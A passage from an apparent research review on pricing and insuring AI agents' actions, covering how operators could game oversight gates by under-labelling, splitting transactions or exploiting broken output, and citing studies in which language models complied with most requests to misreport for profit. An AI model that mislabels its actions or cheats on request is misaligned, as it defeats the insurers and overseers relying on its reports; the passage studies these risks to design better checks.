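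The insurer checks the declaration by comparing the agent's record with what it expects from the declared model, including how often the agent produces unreadable output or attempts destructive actions. Chen assumes that this check never flags an honest operator. If it wrongly flagged 5% of honest operators in the $1,000 example, the average loss across all honest operators would be $33. No finite penalty can deter a profitable false declaration if the checks have no chance of detecting it.

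### Whether broken output can pay

A model sometimes produces a tool call that the gate cannot interpret. If the gate treats the failure as safe and free, an unreliable model may appear cheap to insure. Chen compares the average charge for a successful action, μ, with the action's business value, *V*, and the cost to the operator when it fails, *C*. More failures benefit the operator when

μ > *V* + *C*

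A fee of at least μ − *V* − *C* for each failure removes the benefit. When a call is unclear, the gate also reserves enough to cover the most expensive plausible interpretation. For example, if the call could be either a refund that needs a $200 reserve or an email that needs $400, the gate reserves $400.

To illustrate the incentive, Chen uses an average reserve of 7,131 from earlier experiments and assumes a business value of 1,350 and a failure cost of 500. The operator then loses 5,782 per action with a reliable model, but 500 with a model whose calls always fail. Chen finds that the operator does better with the failing model in 45 of 48 combinations of business value and failure cost.

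The always-failing model comes from a six-run pilot in which the model Kimi-K2.5 produced unreadable output every time. In a larger set of runs, the failure rate was about 36%. At that rate, the example is weaker, but the result of about −3,901 is still better than the reliable model's.

Counting the full reserve as a cost matters more. The reserve was about five times the average loss of 1,350 from a destructive action. If the operator instead borrowed the reserve at 10% a year and the insurer returned the unused part after a month, borrowing would cost about 59. Adding the average loss would bring the total to about 1,409, which is still less than the 1,850 at which broken output becomes profitable.

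An operator that did nothing would get zero, which is better than either result. This is true whenever broken output is the better choice under Chen's formula and failure has no benefit of its own, because a charge greater than *V* + *C* is also greater than *V*, so the action isn't worth taking. The incentive would be more realistic if a person completed the failed task outside the gate, because the operator would then get the business value without the charge, but Chen's formula does not include that case.

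### What the tests found

*Insuring Every Action* tests whether the gate treats different forms of the same transaction alike. With a reserve budget of 500, the gate held back a $500 refund because the refund needed a reserve of 675. But ten $50 coupons each counted as a small payment, so they needed no reserve and the full $500 went out.

A revised gate added up the value of the coupons and charged 1.5 times the total above $50, so the ten coupons needed a reserve of 675, the same as the single refund. If it still approved coupons one at a time, the first would carry no charge and the next six would use 450 of the budget, so $350 would be gone before the gate refused the eighth. The revised gate therefore calculated the charge for the whole series before allowing any of it. That works if the agent submits all ten coupons together, but the gate can't count coupons that the agent has not yet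 decided to issue.

Other tests concerned under-labelling. In one, the gate classified a destructive action correctly even though the tool had a harmless-sounding name. In another, it misclassified a destructive action, set a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000 and let the action go ahead. A stricter version with a closer check of the action's effect corrected the error. These scripted tests targeted known weaknesses, so they cannot measure how often an agent would find one on its own.

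The paper also reports a live experiment in which GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 each worked on two database tasks. The first was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the second was to clean up rows marked as out of date. Each task had five settings, one with no gate and four that paired two versions of the gate with budgets of 500 and 6,500. Five runs of each combination of model, task and setting made 150 runs in all.

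With the smaller budget, the gate that used safe defaults prevented all the losses seen without a gate, which were $1,350 per run on the first task and $700 on the second. After its first refusal, the models went on to propose an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further actions that carried a charge:

| Model | Retiring a table | Cleaning up rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
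| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other. Each average comes from only five runs, so the experiment gives little basis for ranking the models.

It also provides no evidence of how the models respond to a price. The description of the experiment does not say whether the models were told the charge or the remaining budget, and the paper leaves agents that plan around the charges to future work. A model that tried again after a refusal may simply have been trying to finish its task. The count includes any later proposal with a charge, even a safer alternative, so it does not distinguish evasion from a sensible second attempt. An experiment on prices would need to compare models that know the charge with models that face the same refusals but don't know it.

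When the larger budget allowed the table to be deleted, both GPT models deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two. The budget would also have covered the deletion in the other three runs, so a shortage of reserve does not explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 left the table in place.

### Where the classification problem goes

Chen's proofs assume that the insurer measures exposure correctly, updates the total before pricing the next action and knows which accounts are under common control. The results depend heavily on these assumptions. For example, the proof that spreading actions gains nothing starts with a contract that counts every action towards one total, however the action is labelled and whichever related company takes it. The result follows easily from that. Enforcing such a contract would be harder, because the insurer would have to decide whether two companies with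 some of the same owners are under common control, much as authorities do under laws that combine split transactions.

The classification also depends on who writes the tool specifications. Whether a database change is reversible can depend on whether a backup exists, which the operator knows but the insurer may not. If the operator writes the specification, it can describe an irreversible change as reversible, and the gate will put the action in the wrong class even though it applies its rules correctly. An auditor may find it easier to check one specification than thousands of labels, but a single false entry affects every use of the tool.

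The more cautiously the insurer sets reserves for risky actions, the more reserve an operator saves by passing one off as harmless. In the live experiment, deleting a table needed a reserve of about 6,359, nearly five times the loss it caused, while an action that only adds data needs none.

Chen acknowledges that the combined proof covers only the five listed forms of gaming and assumes that the operator keeps the same model throughout the contract. It does not cover a sixth form, in which an operator makes its agent look safer than it is by choosing the actions used to calibrate the charges. Chen suggests that the insurer may need to calibrate on a separate sample that the operator does not control.

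The proofs also do not show that charging produces a real response. The foundations paper explicitly does not claim that charges make an agent's results safer. If there is no safer way to do the task, the agent just stops. Discouraging one risky step may also lead to a worse outcome later. The guarantee covers the total charge that the gate allows, and it holds only if the gate's estimates are high enough.

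### Who assigns the class in two other proposals

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding payments and compensating customers when an agent's work goes wrong. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose trace-economic underwriting, which prices insurance using a log of what the agent did. Neither relies on the agent to label its own actions:

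| Proposal | Who or what assigns the class | Unit of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | The gate, from the tool's specification | Action |
| Hua and colleagues | The customer and the agent's provider, in a signed agreement | Job |
| Xu and colleagues | A fixed program, from the agent's log | One task for one customer |

Under the Agentic Risk Standard, a job is either *fee-only* or *fund-involving*. In a fee-only job, such as preparing slides, a neutral account holds the agent's fee until an evaluator checks the work. In a fund-involving job, such as exchanging currency, the agent also needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. The customer can then buy cover from an underwriter, who estimates the risk, sets the premium and may require a deposit from the provider. In one example, cover for a $10 currency exchange costs $0.20 and requires a $1 deposit.

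Falsely labelling a job as fee-only would avoid the premium, but it would also stop the system from releasing the money the agent needs, which discourages under-labelling. This safeguard applies only to money that passes through the system, so an agent that already has access to a company's code could still damage it during a fee-only job. Customers also have less reason to disguise a job because they can openly decline cover and accept the risk, though this does not protect others whom the agent might harm.

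The underwriter pays for covered losses, so it has a reason not to underestimate risk. Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which the average chance of failure was 15%. An underwriter with perfect risk estimates and no profit margin sold cover on about 45% of jobs and lost 1,412. One that mistook every risky job for a safe one charged no premium, covered 82% of jobs and lost 67,483. Hua and colleagues modelled mistakes as fixed error rates and left strategic behaviour, such as a provider deliberately making its work look safer, to future research.

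Trace-economic underwriting uses a program to sort each logged step into a class such as reading, sending a message or deleting. Documented rules then convert the steps into an expected insured loss in dollars. Expert auditors accepted 295 of 300 such labels unchanged. The price also depends on the customer's profile and the value of its assets, because deleting a record does more harm at a financial firm than in a test environment. A customer who can't change an action's class could still pay less by understating the harm the action could do.

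On simulated customers, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 for a single price per product. The simulated losses came from rules and public incidents, not insurance claims, so the method may be less accurate on real losses. Xu and colleagues also tested their risk score on 5,000 real coding logs. Its accuracy was 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while a neural network reached 0.676. They still prefer their risk score because customers and claims staff can inspect its rules.

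In the simulation, a flat fee made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. As they left, the remaining customers were riskier on average and the price rose.

Xu and colleagues propose ordering a review only when it is expected to save more in claims than it costs. On 1,000 real coding logs, this meant reviewing 18.8% of tasks, compared with 51.3% under an alternative that used a panel of AI models. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases was about $3,100 under both. An insurer that pays for both claims and reviews has a reason to follow such a rule.

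## Experiments on honest reporting when a label costs money

The condition for under-labelling includes a cost of lying. Theory doesn't determine its size, but experiments can measure it, at least in people. Researchers have tested many times whether people report honestly when a false report pays, and some have recently run the same tests on language models.

### Lying when nobody can check

In the usual test, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the experimenter pays more for higher numbers. The experimenter can't tell whether any one participant lied, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a group average well above that shows that some people did.

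Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies of honest reporting in economics, psychology and sociology. People lied far less than economists had long assumed, and on average gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If an experimenter pays one cent per spot on a reported die roll, honest reports earn 3.5 cents on average and always reporting a six earns 6 cents. A group that took a quarter of the difference would earn about 4.1 cents on average.

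Such an average can come from a few people who always report a six, or from many who exaggerate slightly. With two risk tiers, slight exaggeration is impossible because a label is either right or wrong. If people took the same share of the possible gain when labeling, then without audits they would under-label about 25 of every 100 high-tier actions. This is only a rough estimate, since someone who would report a three as a four might refuse to label a deletion a routine update.

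### Adding audits, fines and a tax rate

Tax games are closer to metered oversight because they add a charge and a chance of detection. A participant receives some income, declares all or part of it and pays tax on the declared part. The experimenter audits some declarations and fines people for what they hid. Fifteen Israeli psychology students played the first such game in 1978. *40 Years of Tax Evasion Games* (Alm and Malézieux, 2020) pooled data from 70 papers, with 256,801 observations on 16,467 people.

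More frequent audits and higher fines both made people more likely to declare everything, and each had more effect when the other was high. Among people who still hid some income, a higher fine had a less favorable effect on how much they declared when an audit was more likely. This may be because strict enforcement persuades hesitant evaders to declare everything, which leaves a more determined group behind.

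Audits had a more consistent effect than fines. In an earlier review by Malézieux, more audits raised compliance in about 80% of tax games, and higher fines did in about 70%. This is some reason not to replace audits with heavier penalties, although a count of studies doesn't show which measure has the larger effect. Choosing whom to audit based on what people had declared worked better than random selection under two of the rules tested, but not under the others.

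Higher tax rates reduced compliance in the games. Standard theory predicts the opposite when the fine is a multiple of the unpaid tax, so that a higher rate raises the fine in step with the gain from cheating. In metered oversight, the fee gap between tiers corresponds to the tax rate, so an operator that raises its high-tier fee may get more false labels even if its penalties rise in proportion.

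People also complied more when the tax went back to the participants or to a real public good, which gives some support to returning oversight fees to the group that pays them. The wording of the instructions may matter too. In one experiment that Alm and Malézieux describe, compliance was around 50% when the instructions invited people to declare any share of their income, and close to 100% when the instructions directed them to declare it. The pooled data do not clearly confirm that effect.

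The participants in these experiments were individuals, often students, playing for small sums. In a company, one employee may write the labelling rule while another benefits from the saving, and neither may feel that they have lied. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of each effect than of its size.

### A field study that cannot be used

A 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported a field experiment in which customers of a car insurer stated their own mileage, with higher mileage meaning a higher premium. Customers who signed an honesty statement at the top of the form appeared to report more miles than those who signed at the bottom. The study would be highly relevant if it were sound, because drivers who declare their own risk and pay accordingly are in much the same position as an operator that labels its own actions.

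The data were fabricated. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, published the evidence in 2021, and the journal retracted the paper that year. *A scandal in Tedhemia* (2021) recounts that the spreadsheet used two fonts, and that the rows in one font seem to be copies of the rows in the other, with a random number between 0 and 1,000 added to each car's starting mileage. The paper's laboratory experiments are not good evidence for the claim either. The original authors and two colleagues had already failed to replicate them in six studies published in 2020, and Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later raised separate doubts about the data in one of the original experiments. The study therefore provides no evidence about how often people misstate their own risk, or about whether an honesty statement would improve risk labels.

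### Telling a machine to do the reporting

An operator can also leave the reporting to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine reports for them.

Their participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per spot reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the numbers themselves. The others instructed a simple program in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each possible roll, choose a set of example reports to train the program on, or turn a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the first study, with 597 people, those in the delegation groups had to use the program. In the second, with 801, they could choose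 to report for themselves, and about half did. Honesty rates were almost the same in both studies:

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Writing "if the roll is 1, report 6" is plainly a lie, but turning a dial towards profit lets the machine decide how to make it.

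The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference. Only people who chose the extreme "maximize accuracy" setting counted as honest, so someone who chose the next setting counted as a partial cheat even if the program changed just a few spots. Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers reported, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held.

The 95% figure also needs care because the experimenters knew the true rolls, which tends to make people more honest. Honesty also cost a participant only 25 cents in total, or about 3 cents for each of the eight rolls that were not sixes. The experiment shows that most people wouldn't lie for 3 cents when someone could check, but not what they would do for the $4.90 fee gap used earlier.

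### Whether language models go along with cheating

The rules and the dial controlled fixed algorithms. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from the model than from the human agent.

Machine agents obeyed requests to cheat more often than human agents did. Köbis and colleagues gave four models 55 instructions that their writers had classed as requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. About half of the human agents who received such requests refused, although they had a financial incentive to comply.

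A fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. According to figures in the preprint by Köbis and colleagues, agents responded to 145 requests for full cheating as follows:

| Income declared | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 35% | 35% |
| Part of it | 39% | 4% |
| None of it | 26% | 61% |

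The models were no less likely than people to be fully honest. But people who underreported their income often hid only part of it, while models that underreported nearly always hid all of it. Partial lies are impossible with only two risk tiers, so the gap between people and models could be smaller for labels than for income. That would depend on whether the 39% who hid only part of their income would choose the true label or the false one.

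Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings: a reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting. They placed each warning either at the end of the user's request or in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Of the six combinations, the prohibition at the end of the request worked best in both tasks. In the die task, it was the only one that made the three newer models mostly honest. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, became mostly honest under all six.

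All four models date from 2023 and 2024, several generations behind the agents that companies now use. Current models may refuse more often, but the results for these four give no reason to assume so, since the oldest was the easiest to correct.

### What "keep costs down" might do

Suppose an agent labels its own actions, high-tier actions cost more to check, and the operator tells the agent only to keep costs down. This instruction resembles the dial in the experiments, because the operator asks for a result without mentioning labels and can later say that it never asked for false ones. The experiments suggest that people find this kind of instruction much easier to give than an explicit request to cheat.

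These experiments do not show that a language model would under-label risk when asked to save money. The dial controlled an algorithm that Köbis and colleagues had built to inflate the numbers, and the language models received instructions that their writers had classed as requests to cheat. An agent asked to save money, by contrast, can do so honestly, by taking fewer steps or choosing a cheaper tool. The dial also set profit directly against accuracy, whereas an operator may want both low costs and correct labels.

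The results on rules and prohibitions suggest two inexpensive precautions. An operator could write out which actions belong in which tier. Whoever wrote those rules would then have to put any false label in writing. The operator could also end each request with a ban on choosing a lower tier than the rules require. Köbis and colleagues consider such specific bans hard to scale because every task needs its own, but labelling is a single recurring task, so one sentence might cover most cases. An operator that privately welcomes low labels has no reason to add the ban, though an insurer or auditor could require it.

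Operators can also get low risk labels without asking for them, by choosing an agent that under-labels. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing how each had reported past die rolls, and people preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. A company comparing models on total oversight cost could make the same choice without noticing, because a model that under-labels would look cheaper than one that labels correctly.

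### Auditors who don't depend on the audited

An operator's insurer or regulator could change who pays labellers instead of trying to make them more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The fee was often less than the cost of taking the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

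The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly picked about half for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant.
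- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made repeat checks at plants under the old system. Fine airborne particles provide the clearest comparison. If auditors wanted to pass a plant without drawing attention, they would report readings just inside the legal limit:

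| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, a pattern called *bunching*. The repeat checks show that this came from false reports rather than from plants keeping their emissions just under the limit.

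Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the change, because some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one.

Plants under the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. Capping the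 highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Penalties help explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. The regulator kept its harshest measures for plants far over the limit, so more honest reports put those plants at risk of severe penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. An AI operator would have less reason to change its agents' behaviour if accurate high-risk labels only raised its bill slightly.

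Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there is no randomized comparison to isolate its effect. The parts may also depend on one another. If auditors weren't randomly assigned to plants, for instance, a plant could still look for a lenient one.

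The closest parallel for AI agents is an operator that buys risk labels from an outside company and can switch to another if it dislikes the results. An insurer or regulator could instead assign the labelling company, pay it the same amount whatever tier it chose, and relabel a sample. A flat payment also removes the vendor's reason to over-label. If the fee gap is $4.90 and each label has a 20% chance of a recheck that always finds false labels, a $24.50 penalty would remove the gain from under-labelling. If checks caught 1% of false labels, the penalty would have to be $490.

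Two differences weaken the parallel. Engineers can measure a pollutant again and get a similar number, while two honest reviewers may disagree about whether an action is high-risk. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment does not show whether the regulated companies would have paid for it.

### What agents do when tool calls cost money

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 limit or price the tool calls of language-model agents. Most of these calls are searches or other lookups, which don't count as actions in the sense used here, but the experiments can still show whether a model responds to a cost at all.

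Prices have had modest effects. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave models a budget and a price per call. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still regularly exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama and Mistral models responded only weakly to price, and Gemma often overspent even when calls cost more than $50. The models were fairly good at picking the most useful call, but poor at ranking a longer series of calls by usefulness.

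*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to risk tiers because it gave agents tools with different prices per call and a hard budget for each task. Agents often overspent, and reporting the costs in the prompt wasn't enough to keep them within budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) is less informative here because it charged $0.001 for every search or page visit, so an agent couldn't save money by choosing one kind of call over the other.

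Some prompts tell the agent when to cut back, which makes it harder to tell why its behaviour changed. In *JET* (2026), an agent answers questions about a code repository. Each call uses one unit of a budget, and the agent sees how many units remain. The prompt advises three to five searches in a turn while at least 70% of the budget is left, and no more than one search or one look at a file when less than 10% remains. An agent that cuts back under this prompt may just be following the advice.

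Strict caps reduce calls, but they can also reduce accuracy. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions from a large database. With a cap of 10 calls, the agent ran out before finishing on 118 of 258 questions and answered 63.6% correctly. With 30 calls, it ran out on only 11, and caps above 30 brought no measurable gain. The agent averaged about 13 turns when the cap was loose, but caps below 20 calls still lowered accuracy because some questions needed far more than the average. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether a model can work out what a vague remark in a conversation refers to. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on this task rose from 23% with one call to 64% with six and 74% with sixteen.

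*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) measures this trade-off as the accuracy lost for each call saved. The equivalent for metered oversight would be the extra harm for each review avoided. None of the results described here shows whether agents bundled several tasks into one call to save money.

An agent that overspends on searches could still respond more strongly to the price of a risk label than to the price of a search. It has a reason to pay for a search, because skipping one may lead to a wrong answer. But it can choose a false low label without giving up anything it needs for the task, and may finish sooner because it doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. Training in honesty could instead make the agent less responsive to the price of a label.

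None of these experiments varied the price of a risk label and measured which label an agent chose. A fairly simple test would be to give an agent refunds, deletions and emails that independent reviewers had already sorted into risk tiers, and randomly vary the stated fee for the high tier from nothing to several dollars. Review would have to take equally long at every fee, because an agent might choose a low label to avoid the wait rather than the charge. Researchers would also need to record the agent's actions, since a high fee might lead it to split a refund or not issue it. The fee would be the likely cause if false low labels became more common as it rose. If they were just as common when the high tier was free, changing the fee would probably do little to correct them.

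## Insurance and bank data where the insured or the bank reports its own risk

Employers and banks have long faced charges that depend on risks they report themselves. An employer tells its insurer what jobs its workers do, and a large bank may estimate how likely its own borrowers are to default. Nobody assigned these charges at random, so the data are weaker evidence of causation than experimental data. But they come from organisations with large sums at stake, which are more like an operator with many agents than students in a tax game are.

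Researchers check whether reported risk is too low by comparing it with a measure from a source that gains nothing from the label, such as a household survey or a record of defaults. A gap between the two could come from a fault in either measure. Misreporting becomes a more likely explanation if the gap widens when a high label gets more expensive, or if it is widest among those who would save the most from a low label. A retailer could do the same by comparing its refund labels with its payment processor's records from before and after a rise in the review fee.

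### What employers report about their workers

Workers' compensation insurance covers injuries at work. Employers in California pay a premium for every $100 of payroll, at a rate that depends on the type of job. *Fraud in Workers' Compensation Payroll Reporting* (Neuhauser and Donovan, 2009) lists 1997 rates of $0.62 for office clerks and $35.08 for roofers earning less than $20 an hour. At those rates, insuring a roofer who earned $30,000 a year cost $10,524. Relabelling the roofer as a clerk would have cut that to $186.

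Zachry (2022), in *Simple Concepts for a Complex System*, gives the example of a roofing company that reports 26 office clerks and one roofer. Other false reports are harder to spot. Better-paid roofers tend to have fewer injuries, so their insurance rate is lower. Dugo (2022) explains that a dishonest employer can claim to pay $60 an hour instead of $20 and report a third of the true hours, which leaves the payroll total correct.

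Neuhauser and Donovan estimated true payroll from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households whose answers don't affect anyone's premium. Their sample had about 1,000 working households in California each month. They assigned each worker to an insurance class by industry and occupation, added up the earnings in each class and compared the totals with what employers had reported for 1997–2005. An employer that cut its workforce would lower both figures, so the comparison separates hidden payroll from real cuts.

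Even honest employers would report less than the survey total, because some pay, such as the extra hourly rate for overtime, doesn't count towards the premium. Neuhauser and Donovan therefore calculated the missing payroll twice, assuming that full reporting would be either 89% or 92% of survey earnings:

| Year | Average premium per $100 of payroll | Missing payroll, if 89% is full reporting | Missing payroll, if 92% is full reporting |
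|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $2.47 | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| 1998 | $2.35 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 1999 | $2.30 | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| 2000 | $2.68 | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| 2001 | $3.49 | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| 2002 | $4.66 | 6.8% | 9.4% |
| 2003 | $5.74 | 9.6% | 12.0% |
| 2004 | $6.11 | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 2005 | $5.23 | 6.3% | 8.7% |

A straight line fitted to the nine years gives about 1.4 percentage points more missing payroll for each extra dollar of premium, but the fit is loose. Missing payroll jumped in 1999 although premiums had fallen slightly, and it dropped in 2001 although premiums had risen by 30%. Neuhauser and Donovan rely most on the improvement after 2003, when legal reforms brought premiums down, because cheating that was spreading steadily would not have reversed. But the improvement began in 2004, the year when the table's premiums, which are those of 1 January, were highest.

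The differences between types of job are much larger. For the fifth of job classes with the lowest premiums, employers reported more than 105% of the payroll that the survey implied, compared with about 40% for the fifth with the highest premiums. The excess suggests that employers reported some payroll from expensive classes under cheap ones. This relabelling leaves total payroll unchanged, so it doesn't appear in the yearly figures above.

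A systematic error in matching survey occupations to insurance classes could produce a similar pattern. Neuhauser and Donovan tried alternative matches and followed individual classes over time, and both approaches supported the original result. They also looked for employers who avoided premiums by treating employees as independent contractors. The share of workers who called themselves self-employed fell over the period in both risky and safe jobs, but some workers may not have known how their employer had classified them.

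Employers who misclassify workers can also raise premiums for employers who report honestly. The insurance rate for a class is roughly its injury costs divided by its reported payroll. If employers report only 40% of roofers' payroll but all of their injuries, the rate is 2.5 times what it would be with full reporting. Neuhauser and Donovan estimate that premiums in the riskiest fifth of classes averaged 10 times those in the safest fifth, but would have been only three to four times as high if everyone had reported honestly. The inflated rate makes cheating more profitable and pressures honest competitors to cheat too.

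If an insurer priced agents' high-risk actions by dividing its losses by the number of such actions reported, it would create the same cycle. A fee that covers only a reviewer's time would not, because an action that never reaches the reviewer doesn't raise the cost of reviewing the others.

California's insurers had limited reason to stop the cheating. The inflated rates covered their costs, and an insurer that audited more strictly would have lost dishonest customers without attracting honest ones. The industry's rating bureau re-audited about 3,000 of 600,000 policies a year, or 0.5%. Companies that compete to label agents' actions could face similar pressure to be lenient.

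### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Capital usually costs a bank more than deposits do, so banks want lower capital requirements. Under the first Basel rules, an ordinary company loan required the same percentage of capital regardless of the borrower. The second set of rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed banks to use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance of failing to repay within a year. A higher estimate means the bank needs more capital.

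Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, calculate that lowering a typical estimate of default probability from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the share of a loan that counts towards the capital requirement from 90% to 75%. If a bank needs capital equal to 8% of that share, the requirement for a $10 million loan falls from $720,000 to $600,000. The bank saves only the extra cost of raising the $120,000 difference from shareholders instead of borrowing it.

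A bank can lower a risk estimate slightly without reporting anything plainly false, but an operator that files a deletion as a routine update has mislabeled it. This difference disappears if the tier is set by a risk score that the operator's own model gives each action.

Low estimates may also be honest. Defaults are rare, and two careful analysts can disagree about the same company. To show that incentives matter, researchers have to find errors that correlate with the capital saved rather than with the difficulty of the estimate.

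Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the new method, which based capital requirements on the banks' own models. The supervisor had to approve each model first, so these banks switched one group of loans at a time. Meanwhile, they also estimated risk for loans whose capital requirements did not yet depend on the estimates. A company that borrowed from two banks could therefore have one loan where a low estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold and another where it didn't, although both banks were estimating the same company's risk.

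Banks' estimates of default rates for the same company in the same year were 22–29% lower where they affected capital requirements, which reduced those requirements by 12.5–17.5%. If the banks had used actual default rates instead, the capital required for all the loans under the new method would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher. Estimates that did not affect capital requirements were not too low in the same way. Banks under-reported risk most when they had little capital to spare or when lending was a large part of their business.

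Banks charged interest rates that were about as high, or higher, on the loans with the lower risk estimates. This suggests that they knew how risky the borrowers were, which makes an honest mistake less likely. Poor modelling is also a less likely explanation because banks had to seek approval first for models that had performed well and had enough past data, so the first estimates to affect capital should have been among the better ones.

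Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They found no significant change in a bank's default estimate when an existing loan moved to the new method. But banks underestimated default rates by more on loans issued in the year after the reform than on loans issued in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. An operator could likewise reduce its oversight bill without changing any existing label, by choosing the classifier version that gives new actions lower tiers.

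Banks that adopted the new method also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with low estimated risk. One aim of the reform was to steer banks towards safer borrowers. But the estimates understated risk the most for the companies that were rated low-risk, and the new loans were at least as risky as loans under the old method. Lending therefore followed reported risk rather than actual risk. Operators might similarly give agents more of the work that is classified in tiers with lower oversight charges.

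Plosser and Santos compared the risk estimates that 15 large banks in the United States made for the same loans. Their sample covered 14,870 syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower, between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate with the median of the banks sharing the loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

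Banks with less capital reported lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates of default probability were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median estimate of 0.7%. The link was stronger for loans that made up a large part of the bank's portfolio, where a low estimate saves more. Reverse causation would not explain this link, because reporting lower risk raises a bank's capital ratio.

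Plosser and Santos tested several innocent explanations for the link between low capital and low risk estimates. Poor skill should produce errors in both directions, not a bias towards low estimates. The link remained when they compared each bank with itself at other times, which counts against the explanation that some banks are more relaxed about risk, and so hold less capital and honestly see less danger. It was even stronger on new loans among lead banks, which have other reasons to take part, such as arrangement fees. This counts against the explanation that banks may join only the loans they consider safe. The estimates of low-capital banks also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they left out of their reports.

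The design measures a bank's bias by comparing its estimates with those of other banks, so it can't show whose estimate was closest to the truth. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect their capital requirement. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks still had a reason to develop models that would give favourable results later.

### What trading losses reveal

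Trading tests a bank's risk reports faster than lending does, because the bank learns its trading gains and losses every day. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses banks' reported value at risk, here a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports accurately should exceed its figure 0.63 times a quarter on average. This rate applies to both cautious and reckless banks, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger figure.

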